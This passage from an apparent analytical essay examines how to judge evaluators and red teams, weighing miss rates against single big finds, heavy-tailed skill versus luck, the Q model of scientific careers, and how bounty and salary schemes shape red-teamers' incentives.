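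Even an unrealistic test can rule an evaluator out. If an evaluator misses flaws that are easier to find than natural ones, nobody should rely on its reports of no flaws. A high score on such flaws is weaker evidence, because the evaluator may do worse on the flaws a company actually has.

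## When the biggest hit is the right thing to judge by

Miss rates and false-alarm rates matter most to someone who plans to rely on an evaluator's clean reports. A company that mainly wants to find and fix dangerous flaws may care more about the worst flaw a red team finds, and then it makes sense to judge the team by its biggest hit.

### One severe flaw or a hundred minor ones

Suppose one red team reports a hundred flaws that would each have cost a company $1,000, and another reports one flaw that would have cost $1 million. The second team prevented ten times as much damage, but a count of finds would rank it far below the first.

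Uneven results can be an advantage. A steady team whose finds average 5 points in severity, with a standard deviation of 1, can expect the worst of 20 finds to score about 6.9. An erratic team whose finds average 4, with a standard deviation of 2, can expect its worst of 20 to score about 7.7. An employer who cares only about the worst flaw should prefer the erratic team. This assumes that the ratings are accurate, so that the spread reflects real differences between flaws.

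Value is often this unequal when people search for rare successes. *The inequality of A/B testing* cites Azevedo and colleagues' study of experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) explains that if the quality of ideas has sufficiently heavy tails, a company with a limited number of users to test on should run many small tests instead of a few precise ones, because a crude test is enough to spot an enormous success. By the same logic, a red team that expects one flaw to outweigh all the others should try many approaches briefly and follow up the most alarming results.

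### When an extreme result is strong evidence of skill

A big hit can also be strong evidence of an evaluator's skill if skill has heavier tails than luck. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) works through the case where skill and luck are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, so r is 0.5 and a score of 4 implies an expected skill of 2. The table keeps both standard deviations at 1 but replaces one normal distribution at a time with a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails.

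| Score | Expected skill, both normal | Expected skill, heavy-tailed skill and normal luck | Expected skill, normal skill and heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 1.4 |

r is 0.5 in every column, yet a score of 8 is superb evidence of skill in one case and no better than a score of 4 in another. Among values at least 4 standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% reach 5 in a normal distribution, compared with about 24% in a double-exponential one. An extreme score therefore probably got most of its height from whichever ingredient has the heavier tail.

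*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* proves a general version of this for skill and luck that are independent. If luck's tails are lighter than exponential, the expected skill of people above a cutoff keeps rising as the cutoff rises, provided skill has no ceiling. If luck's tails are heavier than exponential and sufficiently heavier than skill's, the expected skill eventually falls back to the average of the whole field. (Double-exponential luck is on the boundary, which is why the last column levels off.)

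The proof assumes that luck is independent of skill, and several readers objected that this is a strong assumption. Suppose the scores of evaluators within one standard deviation of average skill include normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 2, while everyone else's scores include no luck. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from the near-average group, even though no one's luck has heavy tails.

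The luck in an evaluator's average over hundreds of forecasts or verdicts is roughly normally distributed if the cases are mostly unrelated. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results?* points out that normal errors hardly matter if the best candidate is 10 standard deviations better than the mean. Neyman replies that we rarely know how large the errors are, and this uncertainty gives luck heavier tails from our point of view.

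A single red-team find is harder to interpret. If a few flaws are vastly more serious than the rest, a red-teamer can make a huge find by stumbling on one of them. This inequality makes the biggest find very valuable, but also weaker evidence of the finder's skill, unless skill is just as unequal. We have little data on this for red-teamers but a great deal for scientists.

### Hits in scientific careers

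In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years, measuring each paper by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he published after his university had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists published their top paper early or in mid-career, but only because they published more papers then.

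If every paper were a draw from the same lottery, scientists would differ only in how many tickets they bought. Sinatra and colleagues tested that model, and it failed to reproduce how citations of the top paper rise with the number of papers, or how they relate to citations of the same person's other papers. A better model was

impact = Q × p

where Q is a fixed number for each scientist and p is the luck of the individual paper. Taking logarithms turns this into skill plus luck, with a variance of 0.21 for skill and 0.93 for luck. For a single paper, r is therefore 0.21/1.14, or about 0.18. Someone whose randomly chosen paper ranks among the top one in a thousand has an expected Q better than about 91% of colleagues. That is impressive, but far less exceptional than the paper. After 20 papers, r rises to about 0.82.

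Q depends on the average logarithm of a scientist's citations, so one hit has little effect on it. If a scientist has 20 papers with 10 citations each, and one of them gets 1,000 instead, total citations rise sixfold but Q rises by only 26%. Yet ranking physicists by Q, which reflects their whole record, identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by their most cited paper did.

Q was also fairly stable. For 95.1% of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, the difference in Q between the early and late halves of their careers was within the range expected by chance. The model did less well at predicting individual careers. When Sinatra and colleagues used a scientist's first 20 papers to predict the h-index (a combined measure of output and citations) at 40 papers, the actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of scientists. The figure would be about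 95% if the model's uncertainty were right and roughly normal.

Other reasons for caution are that the main sample leaves out people who quit science early and that Q may partly reflect a scientist's university or field. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an improved model of random citation copying could explain the same data without any hidden talent. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) says the Q model describes differences between people and was not designed to capture changes within a career.

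*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 28 fields in film, music, books and science. Luck accounted for more than half the variation in the impact of single works in every field. In the sciences, though, its share was only 52% to 56%, which puts r for a single paper at 0.44 to 0.48 instead of 0.18. Different samples may explain the gap, and people with few works could make skill appear to vary more than it does.

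Their example of a one-hit wonder is Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca* but has a Q of 4.8, compared with 1,719 for Christopher Nolan. Impact here means the number of ratings on the film website IMDb, which surely favours recent films, so the comparison is unfair to Curtiz.

### How much of the inequality can we predict?

In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), Daniel and Todd reviewed research on many occupations. The top 1% of performers accounted for 4% to over 80% of the total in fields with heavy-tailed results, and for 3% to 3.7% in simpler jobs such as cook or mail carrier. These figures describe past results, but an employer needs to know how much predictions of people's future results would differ, and those predictions can differ much less. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of the review, gives the example of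 a lottery, where winnings are very unequal even though every ticket had the same chance.

In the Q model's figures for physicists, the top 1% of papers receive about 10% of all citations. If everyone wrote the same number of papers, the top 1% of physicists by Q would expect to receive only about 3%. That is still about three times an average colleague's share, but a much smaller advantage than the top papers have over the average paper.

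Daniel and Todd think predictable performance is probably heavy-tailed in many complex jobs where output can grow without much limit. They call this debatable, and the review made them slightly less confident of it. Their best evidence comes from science, where past citations predict future citations and prizes, and International Mathematical Olympiad scores predict later success in mathematics.

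Several readers objected that Daniel and Todd had confused good work with success. The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author on it, but in a market where the winner takes most of the sales, a slightly better book could produce that gap. Others argued that researchers cite papers that already have many citations, so predicting citations from citations is weak evidence of ability. One reply was that this should make a scientist's later papers do better after a big hit, and Sinatra and colleagues found no such rise. The Olympiad results are stronger evidence, because the students earned those scores before they had any citations.

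Another reader pointed to a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. About 55% of the inventions with the highest rating succeeded commercially, and none of those with the lowest did. This suggests that careful assessment can pick out some exceptional prospects before they have a hit.

### Buying a find, hiring a finder, trusting a report

How much weight a dramatic success deserves depends on what an employer is deciding.

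A company paying for a verified flaw can give the find full weight, whatever the finder's skill. The price should depend on how severe the flaw is and how soon someone else would have found it. One of Daniel and Todd's readers similarly argues that being five years ahead of the next person in research is worth far more than being five days ahead.

An employer hiring someone to search for more flaws has to estimate the candidate's future finds per hour by shrinking their past rate toward the average for red-teamers. Suppose red-teamers average one severe find per 1,000 hours, and a candidate has made one in 200 hours. The table shows how the estimate depends on how much find rates vary among red-teamers. It uses the earlier formula for find rates, with hours in place of attempts.

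| Share of severe finds made by the best tenth of red-teamers | Estimate after one severe find in 200 hours | Estimate after none in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | One per 867 hours | One per 1,040 hours |
| 33% | One per 600 hours | One per 1,200 hours |
| 64% | One per 333 hours | One per 2,000 hours |

The find raises the estimate by a fifth if red-teamers are very similar, and makes it six times as high if they are very unequal. According to 80,000 Hours, the top 10% of people produce about a quarter of the output in many regular jobs, and between a third and almost all of it in fields with heavy-tailed results.

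This can change which candidate an employer should hire. Suppose a severe flaw is worth 100 minor ones, and another candidate found 40 minor flaws in 200 hours but nothing severe. On raw results, the candidate with the severe find looks better, with the equivalent of 500 minor flaws per 1,000 hours against the other's 200. After shrinking only the rates of severe finds, the figures in the middle row are 167 for the candidate with the severe find and 283 for the other, so the employer should prefer the other candidate. In the bottom row they are 300 and 250, so the employer should prefer the candidate with the severe find.

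A dramatic success deserves very little weight, compared with measured misses and false alarms, in deciding whether to trust a clean report. A specialist who catches only one severe flaw in five could still be an excellent hire if some of those are flaws nobody else can find, but a clean report from that specialist would be weak evidence that no severe flaws exist.

We can trust a forecaster's probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Distinguishing a true rate of 10% from one of 20% with any confidence takes roughly 100 such forecasts, so one spectacular call is almost no evidence of calibration.

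### What each reward scheme encourages

Paying only for big finds encourages people to take risks. The company often wants this, since a failed search costs it nothing, but it does have to pay to check false alarms. Suppose it pays $50,000 for a severe flaw, and writing a report takes $100 worth of a red-teamer's time. Submitting a report is then worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of being right. If each report costs $500 to check and only 1 in 500 is right, the company would spend $250,000 on checking for every real flaw.

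A $500 deposit, refunded only if the report is right, raises the break-even chance to about 1 in 84, and forfeited deposits would cover nearly all the cost of checking. The deposit could also put off capable newcomers who can't afford to lose $500, so a company might instead limit the number of unchecked reports per person. A single prize for the best find also encourages people to gamble to come first, as in forecasting tournaments.

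Rewarding consistency has the opposite drawback. Suppose one red-teamer finds a minor flaw in each of 50 working weeks, while a colleague looks only for flaws worth 100 minor ones and has a 2% chance of finding one each week. The colleague produces twice as much value on average, but has a 36% chance of finding nothing all year. An employer who dismisses people after a year without a find will soon have a staff that looks only for minor flaws.

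Judging people as a group reduces this problem, since ten such specialists would almost never all find nothing in the same year. Harvard Business School similarly recommends that companies judge employees who run business experiments on overall department and company performance instead of single tests. But someone who does no work can then hide behind the others' finds. In the discussion of their review, Daniel and Todd say that it may be best to base pay on things people control, such as hours worked. For red-teamers, an employer could pay a salary for searching and check the automatic logs to see that the search took place.

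A company can combine these schemes by paying a bounty for each verified find, funding searches according to estimated find rates, and granting trust only on an evaluator's full record. Keeping the rewards separate is difficult because a large bounty brings publicity, and clients may take it as proof that the winner is thorough. Someone who earns only bounties also has good reason to move on once the easy flaws run out, so a lack of reports from that person is weak evidence that a system is safe. If the company wants a clean report it can rely on, it should plant some flaws and pay for a complete examination regardless of what the examination finds.
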